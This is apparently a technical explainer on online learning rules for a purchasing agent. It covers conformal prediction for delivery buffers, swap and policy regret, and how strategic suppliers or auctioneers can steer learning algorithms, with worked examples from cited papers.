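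This can happen even when the data are independent draws from one distribution, if the agent uses the details of each contract. Suppose domestic orders are always 5 days late, overseas orders are always 30 days late, and each order is equally likely to be either kind. An agent that uses 4 days for domestic orders and 29 for overseas orders again has no external regret on average and no coverage.

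Swap regret detects the error because it compares the agent's loss with the loss after replacing every 4-day buffer with 5 days and every 29-day buffer with 30. These replacements reduce the loss from 9 to 0, so the agent's swap regret is 9 per contract.

The general argument is restricted to the contracts on which the agent used one particular buffer. The weighted loss on those contracts is lowest for the buffer that covers 90% of them. If swap regret is low, the agent's loss is close to that minimum. If, in addition, no short interval contains too many or too few of the delays, the agent's buffer must be close to the best one and cover close to 90% of deliveries. Ramalingam and colleagues also prove the converse: under the same smoothness condition, accurate coverage at each threshold level implies low swap regret. Low swap regret also limits how far a counterpart can steer the agent in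 a game.

### A buffer pushed to its maximum

For the supplier that is always 30 days late, the miss rate ends up at 10% and the buffer at about 30 days. Accurate coverage at each level doesn't prevent this, because 30 days is the right buffer for such a supplier. A supplier that profits from long buffers may be late on purpose.

Principato and Stoltz work out how much of this is unavoidable by treating each contract as a round of a game whose two payoffs are a miss (0 or 1) and the length of the range. The agent wants the average of these pairs to approach a target set, such as "at most 10% misses and an average buffer of at most 20 days". David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem shows that the agent can approach a closed convex target set against every opponent exactly when, for each probability distribution the opponent could use, the agent has a response whose average payoff lies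 in the set.

The 20-day target fails the test because a supplier could be 30 days late every time. Only a 30-day buffer would then cover the delivery, and the agent must use it at least 90% of the time, so its average buffer is at least 27 days. No strategy can guarantee an average below 27 days against every supplier, and the cheating rule achieves exactly 27. A guarantee of exact coverage against any sequence therefore can't include a useful guarantee about buffer length.

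Principato and Stoltz's forecasting strategy, described earlier, can still keep buffers shorter if the supplier's behavior turns out to be restricted. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/T when coverage is the only goal, but Principato and Stoltz leave open how quickly an agent can achieve both coverage and short ranges.

The alternative is to allow more misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares the agent with the shortest fixed range that would have covered 90% of outcomes in hindsight. The algorithm keeps its current range until that range has missed too many past outcomes. It then finds the shortest range that would have covered enough of them, widens it by a factor μ and continues. Because the algorithm is deterministic, a supplier gains nothing from predicting its ranges.

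The longest range it ever uses is at most μ times the best one, for any μ above 3. The number of misses can be higher than the target by a factor proportional to

log(1/w)/log(μ),

where w is the smallest width that matters, as a share of the largest. In effect, the algorithm searches for the right scale, and each time the delays move to a larger scale, it has to accept another batch of misses before it can be sure. If the company cares about differences of one day in 30 and accepts ranges up to five times the best, the expression is about 2.1. With a target of 100 misses, it should expect a few hundred in the worst case, because the theorem also leaves a constant factor open.

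Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do substantially better, even if it randomizes and the supplier fixes all its delays in advance. When the data are exchangeable, however, the agent can match the best fixed range with almost no extra misses. No single algorithm gets the best result in both cases, because any agent that guarantees short ranges on every sequence will miss too often on some sequences of independent draws. The company must therefore choose before deployment between protection against hostile suppliers and the best performance with ordinary ones.

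### Outcomes seen only when the range covers them

Suppose the company cancels any order that has not arrived by the end of the buffer and buys the goods elsewhere. It knows that the delivery missed the buffer, but it never learns how late the delivery would have been. The simple update still works because it uses only whether there was a miss. An agent that compares many possible buffers, or retrains its prediction model on the delays, lacks the delays for the cancelled orders, which are the cases it most needs.

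*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) treats each candidate buffer as an arm of a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one option per round and sees the result of that option. When a delivery arrives within the buffer, the agent knows its delay and can work out how every other candidate would have done. When it doesn't, the agent still knows that all shorter buffers would have missed too. The paper adapts a standard algorithm, EXP3.P, to use this extra information. The original algorithm has low external regret with high probability, even against an adaptive counterpart.

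External regret is enough here because the loss is different. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.19 for a covered delivery and 0.91 for a miss, plus a small adjustment for the size of the range. The adjustment shrinks as the run gets longer. The widest range never misses, so its loss is always about 0.19. An agent with low regret can't have a much higher average loss than that, so it can't miss often. The guarantee is weak in that it caps the miss rate but does nothing to keep the ranges short. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ranges stayed moderate, and the results were comparable to those of MVP, which had access to every outcome.

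### Controlling the loss from a decision

A company may care less about its prediction ranges than about the cost of its decisions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) apply the same kind of update to that cost directly in *Conformal Decision Theory*. The agent has a setting λ that makes its decisions more aggressive as it rises. After each decision, it observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and sets

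λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the average loss the company accepts. A factory robot, for example, can adjust the speed of its conveyor belt according to how often it fails to grasp an item, without ever calculating a range.

The guarantee requires a safe setting. If λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be at most ε, whatever happens. Summing the updates as before then gives an average loss of at most

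ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/T.

In the buying case, let λ be the number of days by which the buffer falls short of 30, and let the loss be the value of each late order divided by 500 euros. With the same mix of orders as before, an average loss of 9.50 euros per contract corresponds to lateness on 10% of spending. If the company starts with a six-day buffer and uses a step of 10, its average loss after 1,000 contracts is at most 11.20 euros. This assumes a 30-day buffer works immediately, so K is 1. If the company first has to build up stock and the protection takes effect only after ten contracts, the limit rises to 15.70 euros.

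A safe setting always exists for prediction ranges, since the agent can predict a range that includes every possible outcome, but one may not exist for decisions. If a supplier can take an order and never deliver, even a 30-day buffer doesn't prevent the loss, and the company needs another fallback, such as a second supplier.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot that crossed a university campus among recorded pedestrians. It adjusted how strongly it avoided people, aiming to keep an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest one. It reached its goal faster than a robot that used adaptive conformal inference, because it could ignore uncertainty about people who were not in its way. But when the step size for these adjustments was too small, it adapted too slowly and collided with pedestrians. An average distance of two meters doesn't rule out collisions, since the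 robot can offset a collision by staying far from people the rest of the time.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the update to tighten or loosen a robot's collision constraint, depending on how wrong its predictions of other agents' movements were. The method assumes that prediction errors have an upper bound, though the robot doesn't need to know it. The loss is positive when the robot's constraint is looser than the true one and negative when it is tighter. The guarantee limits only the average loss, so extra caution in an empty square can offset a risky moment in a crowd. A company that wants to prevent the risky moment also needs a hard limit on the agent's actions.

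## Choosing a learning rule that a counterpart cannot steer

Recalibration controls how often deliveries miss the buffer, but the company also cares about what its agent earns. An agent that plays many rounds can learn from its payoffs, and most standard learning rules have low external regret against any sequence of moves by the counterpart.

Low external regret guarantees an agent a minimum payoff. The strategy that secures the security value v mixes single actions and earns at least v per round on average, whatever the counterpart does. At least one of those actions must therefore also average at least v. An agent with low external regret does nearly as well as the best single action, so in the long run it earns at least v per round, minus its average regret per round.

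Hartline gives a bound for exponential weights, a rule that makes an action exponentially more likely as its past total payoff rises. With k actions and payoffs that span a range h, the expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). In the inspection game, where the agent counts or tests parts and v is 2, the bound is 0.21 after 1,000 deliveries. The agent then averages at least 1.79 against any supplier, and at least 3.79 against one that always sends too few parts.

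The bound does not limit what a counterpart can gain by planning around the rule.

### A two-phase plan against a learning agent

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which such planning yields a very high payoff. The counterpart chooses the row and the agent chooses the column. Each cell shows the agent's payoff, then the counterpart's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
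|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.01, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The counterpart gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the agent plays Right. But the agent's best response to Bottom is Mid, and the counterpart then loses 2.

The counterpart's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a fixed mixed strategy when the agent then plays a best response. By definition, the agent breaks ties between best responses in the counterpart's favor. Here the value is 0. If the counterpart commits to Bottom more than half the time, the agent plays Mid and the counterpart earns −2. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, the counterpart earns at most 0 on average, whatever the agent plays.

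Now suppose the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. The counterpart plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Counterpart | Agent | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 5 | 0 |
| 501–506 | Bottom | Left | −6 | 0 |
| 507–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 0 | 988 |
| Total | | | **−1** | **988** |

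After the first phase, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. Left falls below Right after six rounds of Bottom. Mid gains a point in every round of Bottom, but it needs all 500 rounds to catch up, and the game is over by then. The counterpart has used the first half of the game to drive down the total for Mid, the one action that would protect the agent.

The agent's external regret is only 1, because always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0. Its swap regret is 495, because replacing Right with Mid would have gained 494 points and replacing Left with Right would have gained 1.

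### Rules that follow past totals

Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every *mean-based* rule, one that rarely chooses an action whose past total is clearly behind another's. Precisely, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT in a game of T rounds, the rule chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and many other common rules are mean-based.

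The counterpart can work out the totals from its own moves and the agent's payoff table. It doesn't need the agent's code or a record of the agent's choices.

The agent in the example follows a deterministic rule, which can't have low external regret on every sequence. Exponential weights can, but it is still vulnerable to steering. It shifts toward Left slowly because Left is only 0.01 better than Right, so it plays Right almost half the time in the first phase. This lowers the counterpart's payoff, but with the step size behind Hartline's bound, the counterpart still gains about 225 points from the plan over 1,000 rounds and about 57,000 over 100,000.

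A counterpart can still steer a rule that adapts faster. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) discusses a gradient-based rule with low external regret on every stretch of the game. In one three-by-three game, a counterpart that switches its action at the right moments earns 1/2 per round against this rule, which is more than the counterpart's Stackelberg value of 1/3.

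A company can't rely on such plans being too hard for its suppliers to find. A supplier doesn't need the optimal plan to profit, and the two-phase plan above takes almost no computation. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan against mean-based rules in every game. But the proof relies on specially built games that grow with the number of rounds.

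Low external regret is enough if the game is zero-sum, because a floor on the agent's payoff is then also a ceiling on the counterpart's. It is also enough if the agent has only two actions, as in the inspection game, because it then implies low swap regret. The only replacement rule that swap regret adds is exchanging the two actions, and the gain from exchanging them is the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second.

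### Why low swap regret caps the counterpart

In any game with finitely many actions, a counterpart facing an agent with low swap regret can earn at most about its Stackelberg value V per round. The argument, adapted from Deng and colleagues, groups the rounds by the agent's action.

1. For each of the agent's actions b, take the rounds in which the agent played b, and let α be the counterpart's average mix of moves in those rounds.
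2. Let the gap of b be how much more per round the agent would have earned in those rounds with its best response to α. Multiplying each gap by the number of rounds and adding up gives exactly the swap regret.
3. If the gap is zero, b is a best response to α. The counterpart then earned what it would have earned by committing to α, so its average in those rounds is at most V.
4. If the gap is positive, the counterpart can earn more than V. Because payoffs are linear in α, the excess per round is at most C times the gap, where the constant C depends only on the game.
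5. Adding up all the rounds, the counterpart earns at most V·T + C × (swap regret).

In the example, C is 2. The agent's mistake of playing Right instead of Mid cost it 494 points and earned the counterpart 988.

If swap regret grows more slowly than T, the counterpart's average advantage over V shrinks to zero, even if it knows the learning rule and adapts to everything it sees. An agent with this property is *non-manipulable*. No rule with low external regret can hold the counterpart to much less than V, because the counterpart can commit to a strategy close to its Stackelberg strategy and wait for the agent to learn the best response. Deng and colleagues prove this lower bound for games in which the agent has no redundant actions. An action is redundant if some mix of the agent's other actions does at least as well whatever the counterpart plays.

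Low swap regret is also necessary if the company doesn't know which games its agent will play. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a counterpart can earn R/2 more than V·T. The construction gives the counterpart 2^N actions when the agent has N, so a supplier with few options may not be able to exploit the same weakness.

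In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) describe simplicity as a further benefit of non-manipulability, since playing one fixed strategy throughout is among the counterpart's best options. A supplier that understands this has little reason to keep changing its delays. If it kept them steady, past records would be more useful for predicting them. It may still change them for other reasons, or because it is learning too.

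### What the agent earns under the cap

A cap on the counterpart's gain does not guarantee the agent a good payoff. In the buffer game, the supplier's Stackelberg value is 3, which it earns by delivering on day ten every time. An agent with low swap regret learns to use a ten-day buffer and earns only 1 per contract, but it could earn 3 by committing first to a two-day buffer.

When two agents are both learning, one of them can sometimes earn more by committing to a fixed strategy instead. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies games in which both sides use rules with low swap regret. It shows that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one side could earn substantially more by switching from its rule to its Stackelberg strategy. It also identifies games in which a rule with only low external regret does at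 least as well against a low-swap-regret learner as a rule with low swap regret, and sometimes better.

Committing to a strategy works only if the agent knows enough about the supplier's payoffs to choose the right one and the supplier responds to it. Low swap regret requires neither, so it better suits a company that knows little about its suppliers and mainly wants to avoid exploitation.

### Building a rule with low swap regret

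Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret:

1. Run a separate copy of the original rule for each action. The copy for action a recommends a mix of actions to use in place of a.
2. Find a mix p that stays the same when every action in it is replaced with its copy's recommendation.
3. Draw an action from p. Afterwards, show each copy the payoffs of all actions, multiplied by the probability that p gave to that copy's action.

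In the inspection game, suppose the copy for "count" recommends counting with probability 80%, and the copy for "test" recommends it with probability 40%. If the agent follows the "count" copy with probability x and the "test" copy otherwise, it counts with probability 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x). This equals x when x is 2/3, so the agent counts two thirds of the time.

Since the recommendations leave p unchanged, the agent earns exactly what its copies earn together. Low external regret for the "count" copy means that no single substitute for counting would have earned much more. Adding up the copies' regrets shows that the agent has low swap regret.

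Each round takes little computation, since the agent only runs N copies and solves one small system of linear equations, but swap regret requires more rounds than external regret. Mansour and colleagues give a bound on total swap regret proportional to √(TN log N), compared with √(T log N) for external regret, so the agent needs about N times as many rounds for an equally strong guarantee. With 30 possible buffers, a guarantee that would take one year for external regret takes 30 years for swap regret.

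In the three-action game, copies of exponential weights give an average swap regret of at most 0.1 after about 5,300 rounds, or more than 14 years at one contract a day. The table compares the resulting cap on the counterpart's total with what the two-phase plan earns against ordinary exponential weights.

| Rounds | Proven cap with low swap regret | Two-phase plan against exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
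| 1,000 | about 460 | about 225 |
| 100,000 | about 4,600 | about 57,000 |

The proof doesn't show that the more complex rule is safer in a game of 1,000 rounds. The rule's advantage appears in longer games, because the cap grows with √T while the plan's profit grows at least in proportion to T. These figures also assume that the agent learns after each round what every action would have earned. If it sees only the payoff of the action it chose, it has to try different actions to compare them and needs more rounds.

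The agent can also forecast the counterpart's next move and play the best response to the forecast. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang prove in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* that this limits the counterpart to its Stackelberg value if the forecasts are calibrated. The forecasts only need to be calibrated on average across the rounds where they led to the same response. For example, across all the rounds where the agent played Right, the average forecast should match the counterpart's average play. The three-action game then has only three groups of rounds to check, whereas full calibration would require a separate check for every possible forecast.

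The proof resembles the one above. Right is a best response to every forecast in its group, so it is also a best response to their average. If the counterpart had played that average, it would have earned at most V per round. Calibration means its actual play was close to that average, so it can't have earned much more.

Following the leader fails this test in the example. It plays the best response to a forecast that the counterpart will play each action as often as it has in the past. In rounds 507 to 1,000, the forecast probability of Bottom averaged 31%, but the counterpart played Bottom every time.

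Whichever method the agent uses, it has to randomize and keep each draw secret until the counterpart has moved. Fikioris and colleagues point out that no deterministic rule is non-manipulable in every game. In matching pennies, for example, the agent and the counterpart each show one side of a coin, and the counterpart wins if the sides differ. If it can simulate a deterministic agent, it wins every round, while its Stackelberg value is a win in half of them. The company can publish the agent's learning rule as long as it protects the random numbers.

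### When the agent has private information

A supplier may not know how urgently the company needs a part. In a *Bayesian game*, each round begins with a random draw of the agent's type, such as the urgency of its order, which the counterpart doesn't see. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which a counterpart can earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, even if the agent runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each type.

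The earlier proof fails because it groups rounds by the agent's action, and the rules for urgent and ordinary orders group the same rounds differently. Each rule may respond well to the counterpart's average play within its own groups, even though there is no single commitment by the counterpart to which both respond well.

Mansour and colleagues prove that a stronger condition, low *polytope swap regret*, restores the cap. This regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing complete plans, where a plan specifies an action for every type. The number of plans rises quickly, and so does the running time of their algorithm. With three buffers and ten levels of urgency, there are 59,049 plans.

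*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth with *profile swap regret*, which depends only on the average joint play of both sides. It is zero if this average can be split into parts such that the agent plays a best response to the counterpart's mix in each part. Low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for non-manipulability in Bayesian games and in games with several moves, such as bargaining. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time and limits the counterpart's total gain above its Stackelberg value to an amount proportional to √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game.

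An auditor can calculate ordinary swap regret from a log by checking each action in turn, but calculating profile swap regret is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, and no efficient method is known. The company therefore has to rely on the proof and on evidence that the agent runs the algorithm.

### Simpler rules for auctions

Auctions are also Bayesian games, because a bidder usually knows better than the seller what the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that an auctioneer can take all the value from a bidder that uses a standard mean-based rule, such as exponential weights, by changing the auction from round to round.

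The same rule becomes safe if the agent applies it to a different description of its bidding strategy. Suppose the agent bids nothing in the 50% of cases where it values the item least, 100 euros in the next 30% and 200 euros in the top 20%. The description is the list of shares (50%, 30%, 20%), and the agent's expected payoff is a concave function of these shares. After each auction, the agent gives its learning rule the gradient of this function, which shows how the payoff would change if the agent shifted a small share from one bid to another.

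Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* that this works with one buyer and any standard rule for linear payoffs. Their proof uses *linearized regret*, which replaces each round's payoff function with its straight-line approximation at the strategy the buyer used. The seller's revenue exceeds that of the best single-round auction by at most the buyer's linearized regret against always bidding zero. With exponential weights and K possible bids, both this excess and the buyer's ordinary regret are at most proportional to √(T log K).

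Low ordinary regret does not prevent a counterpart from steering the learner. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the buyer does better than every fixed bidding strategy, yet the seller earns more than the benchmark by an amount proportional to T.

Zhao proves a similar result for several bidders. It holds even if the auctioneer changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder can avoid paying by bidding zero. The cap on total revenue holds only if every bidder uses a rule of this kind, which a single company can't ensure.

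A buyer that bids zero in every auction also satisfies the cap on the seller's revenue, since the seller earns nothing from it, but that buyer will rarely win anything. A vendor should therefore state the agent's regret alongside the cap.

### Several agents facing one counterpart

Low swap regret for each agent does not protect a group of agents. Collina and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents and a counterpart each choose 0 or 1. Each agent earns 1 if it matches the counterpart, and the counterpart earns 1 if the two agents choose differently. Both agents use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights.

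If the counterpart alternates between 0 and 1, both agents keep choosing each number about half the time. They draw independently, so they differ in about half the rounds. If the counterpart instead draws its moves at random from a fixed mix, one number will sometimes come up more often by chance. Both agents then lean toward that number and agree more often, which lowers the counterpart's payoff. The counterpart therefore gets a higher payoff by varying its play systematically than by using any fixed mix, even though neither agent has high swap regret.

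The proof guarantees a difference of only about 0.00001 points per round, but this difference doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The benchmark also differs from the Stackelberg value used above. Here, manipulation means that the counterpart earns more than it could with the best fixed mix against the same two learning rules.

Collina and colleagues give a method that protects the whole group. In every round, the agents compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and play their parts in it. If an agent detects another departing from the protocol, it can switch to Blum and Mansour's method and still keep its swap regret low. Nash equilibria can be hard to compute, however, and the paper proves that this difficulty is unavoidable here, because any efficient set of independent rules that gave this protection in every game, together with low external regret, could also be used to compute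 approximate Nash equilibria efficiently.

If the agents belong to one company, they can share secret random numbers and act as a single agent. This reduces the problem to the two-player case, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Ten plants that each choose among three buffers have 59,049 joint actions. Competing companies usually can't share random numbers, because they may not trust each other and regulation often restricts the information they exchange.

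### Budgets

The results so far assume that the agent's choice in one round does not affect what it can afford later. A quarterly spending limit violates this assumption, and no learning rule can then guarantee low regret against every sequence.

Suppose the agent can afford 500 of the next 1,000 contracts, and each of the first 500 would earn a profit of 1. The later contracts may each earn 10, or they may earn nothing, and the agent has to decide whether to buy the early ones before it knows which. If it spends its budget early, it may miss a later profit of 5,000. If it saves the budget, it may earn nothing when it could have earned 500.

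Fikioris and colleagues therefore aim for two weaker properties. The first caps the counterpart's earnings at its *budgeted Stackelberg value*, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy when the agent plays its best response within its own budget. If the counterpart also has a budget, the benchmark lets it commit to two phases, such as spending heavily at first and cautiously later. The second is low regret, relative to the best response within the agent's budget, during any period in which the counterpart draws its moves from a fixed mix.

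Forecasts calibrated for each response provide both the cap and low regret when the agent has no budget, but with a budget they no longer ensure low regret. Suppose the agent alternates between two wrong forecasts about premium parts. One is that the parts are too expensive for their value, and the other is that they are cheap but slightly worse than standard parts. Both forecasts lead the agent to buy standard parts, and their errors may cancel, making the average forecast for that response correct. Yet under the average forecast, the agent should spend part of its budget on premium parts. The agent never discovers this because its forecasts pass the calibration check.

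The algorithm by Fikioris and colleagues adds a second check that gives errors about costs more weight when the budget is tight. It also adapts the first check, because the best response within a budget is often a mix of two actions, such as buying premium parts on 40% of contracts. The adapted check requires forecasts to be calibrated for the two actions and their proportions together. If the agent tracked each action separately, a counterpart could exploit it by varying its moves in ways that look the same to the agent.

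The algorithm never exceeds the budget and runs in polynomial time. The counterpart's expected total is at most its budgeted Stackelberg value times T, plus an amount proportional to √T. That amount also grows as the agent's budget per round shrinks, so a company with a tight budget needs more rounds before this limit is informative.

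## Counting how the counterpart would have responded

Low swap regret limits what a supplier can gain by steering the agent, but the agent might still have done better with a policy that the supplier would have responded to differently. External and swap regret don't measure this possible improvement because they hold the supplier's moves fixed. For the same reason, they count cooperation with a tit-for-tat player as a mistake.

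*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Over 1,000 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each. Each has an external regret of 400, because constant defection would have earned 1,000 if the other player had kept cooperating. But a tit-for-tat player would have defected from the second round on, so constant defection would have earned only 200.8.

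Defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the counterpart does. An agent with low external regret must therefore defect almost all the time, and two such agents each earn about 0.2 per round when they play each other.

### Replaying the whole run

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes the counterpart's reaction. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t when the agent has played a₁ to aₜ and the counterpart has responded in its usual way. Then

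external regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

policy regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

External regret changes only the agent's latest action to a and assumes the counterpart still responds to what the agent actually did. Policy regret replays the run with the agent playing a from the first round, so the counterpart responds to a. Either of the two tit-for-tat players would have earned the same 600 by always cooperating and 200.8 by always defecting, so their policy regret is 0.

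An agent can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after one action, the counterpart always makes the next round worthless, whatever the agent does in it. An agent that keeps repeating this action earns nothing, but no other action would have earned anything in those rounds either, so its external regret stops growing.

Arora and colleagues show how to achieve low policy regret against a counterpart that remembers only the agent's last m actions. The agent divides the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. It plays one action throughout each batch and then gives an ordinary learning rule the batch's average payoff. After the first m rounds of a batch, the counterpart has forgotten everything earlier, so the remaining rounds show what constant use of the action would earn. If the learning rule's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J),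 the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

This guarantee takes much longer to become useful. Suppose the agent chooses among three buffers, sees only the payoff of the one it used, and faces a supplier that remembers one contract. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After 1,000 contracts with EXP3, a standard bandit rule, the bound on average external regret is 0.15. The bound on average policy regret is 0.54 when the contracts are grouped into batches of six. Reducing the policy regret bound to 0.15 takes roughly 45,000 contracts, or more than 120 years at one a day.

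### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some counterparts, including tit-for-tat, no agent can keep both external and policy regret low. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with low external regret defects almost all the time, so its average payoff falls to 0.2, while constant cooperation would have earned 0.6. An agent with low policy regret must average about 0.6, which requires cooperating regularly.

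The example in the paper's main text does not establish the conflict. After two identical actions, the agent earns ½ for repeating the action and 1 for switching. After two different actions, it earns 0 whatever it does. An agent that keeps repeating the sequence a, a, b, b alternates between earning 1 and 0. It averages ½, the same as constant play would earn, and its external regret is negative. The theorem is still correct, as the tit-for-tat case shows.

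The 2018 paper also proves that the conflict disappears if both sides use learning rules that have low external regret and are *stable*, meaning that the last few moves barely affect what they do next. Exponential weights is stable. A counterpart that hardly reacts to recent moves would have acted much the same if those moves had been different, so the two kinds of regret are nearly equal.

However, this result uses a version of policy regret that replaces only the agent's last m actions, with m much smaller than √T, so it leaves out how a slow-learning counterpart would have responded over the whole run. For example, two agents that use exponential weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma both learn to defect, and this version of policy regret does not detect a problem.

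### Two suppliers and one first message

An agent's first move can make high policy regret unavoidable, as with the two unforgiving Prisoner's Dilemma players described earlier. To calculate the loss in a simple case, suppose there are two suppliers. Supplier F gives a 20-euro discount on every contract if the agent's first message is firm, and on none otherwise. Supplier G does the same if the first message is friendly.

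1. Let p be the probability that the agent's first message is firm. It must be the same for both suppliers, because the agent has no information yet that distinguishes them.
2. Over T contracts, the agent's expected discount is 20pT euros from F and 20(1 − p)T euros from G.
3. The right first message would have earned 20T euros from either supplier. The agent's policy regret is therefore 20(1 − p)T against F and 20pT against G.
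4. These two amounts add up to 20T, so at least one of them is 10T or more.

Over 1,000 contracts, every policy loses at least 10,000 euros on average against one of the two suppliers, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin. A better learning rule doesn't help because the agent makes the only decision that matters before it learns anything. External regret doesn't include this loss because no later message would have changed the price.

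Arora and colleagues (2012) prove the general theorem with a similar counterpart, whose first impression of the agent fixes all the agent's later losses. A company can avoid the problem if it knows something about its suppliers before the first message, or if the suppliers forgive a bad start, though forgiveness alone is not always enough.

### Partners that always forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study partners that they call *open-ended*. An agent can recover from any mistake with such a partner. Whatever has happened so far, if the agent commits to one action from now on, it will eventually earn the same average reward as if it had always used that action.

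Suppose the agent and a supplier each choose one of N delivery slots every day, and the agent earns 1 if they choose the same slot and 0 otherwise. For N ≥ 3 and any learning algorithm, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended supplier against which the agent's long-run average falls short of the best fixed slot by at least

½((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as desired. With ten slots, the shortfall is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of slots grows.

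The construction depends on whether the algorithm ever stops exploring. If it does, the supplier chooses slots at random until the agent has almost certainly settled on one. From then on, the supplier will match only the slot that the agent was least likely to settle on. The agent never discovers that it could earn 1 a day by moving there.

If the algorithm keeps exploring forever, the supplier calculates how long the agent is likely to stay with its current slot. The supplier chooses at random for that long and then starts to match the agent, which has usually moved to another slot by that point. Some algorithms may or may not keep exploring, depending on chance, so the supplier uses whichever plan leaves the agent worse off.

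This supplier has to know the agent's algorithm, and in the general case the supplier's strategy may be impossible to program. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

Earlier positive results assumed that some fixed trial period is long enough to evaluate any action, whatever happened before. Even simple learners can violate this assumption. In *fictitious play*, a player responds to how often the other side has used each action. If the agent has chosen the Monday slot for 300 days, a supplier that uses fictitious play won't switch until the agent has chosen Tuesday more than 300 times. Tuesday would look worthless in a 150-day trial, even though it would work well in the long run.

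Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners whose strategies make sense given some plausible belief about the agent. They do not yet have an algorithm with a guarantee for this class of partners.

### Repeated policy regret and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues compare the agent with policies that can react to history, whereas earlier work used constant actions. Their *repeated policy regret* is how much more the agent would have earned by following the best allowed sequence of such policies, with everyone responding to the resulting history. For two tit-for-tat players, this regret is at most 0.4 over the whole run, because the only profitable change is to defect in the last round.

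No agent can keep this regret low without restrictions on both the comparison policy and the counterpart. Liu and colleagues prove that each restriction in the table is necessary by showing what goes wrong without it.

| Restriction | What happens without it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison policy changes slowly. | In a coin-guessing game, the counterpart always shows the side that the agent is less likely to guess. A comparison policy that can change every round guesses every coin correctly. | Benchmarks with a separate rule for each day |
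| The comparison policy has imperfect memory. | A single rule can work out the date from the length of the history and again guess every coin. | Benchmarks that use the history as a calendar |
| The counterpart has imperfect memory. | The counterpart can decide after one exchange whether to cooperate or defect forever. | Suppliers with permanent grudges or loyalties |

Limiting the counterpart's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because it can use its own moves as a record of earlier rounds. A supplier that always repeats what it did the day before needs to remember only one day, but it can carry a decision from the first contract through the entire run.

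Liu and colleagues therefore require the counterpart's memory to fade. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the counterpart's probability of taking any given action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, where γ is a constant below 1. This condition excludes deterministic tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating is either 0 or 1 depending on the agent's last move.

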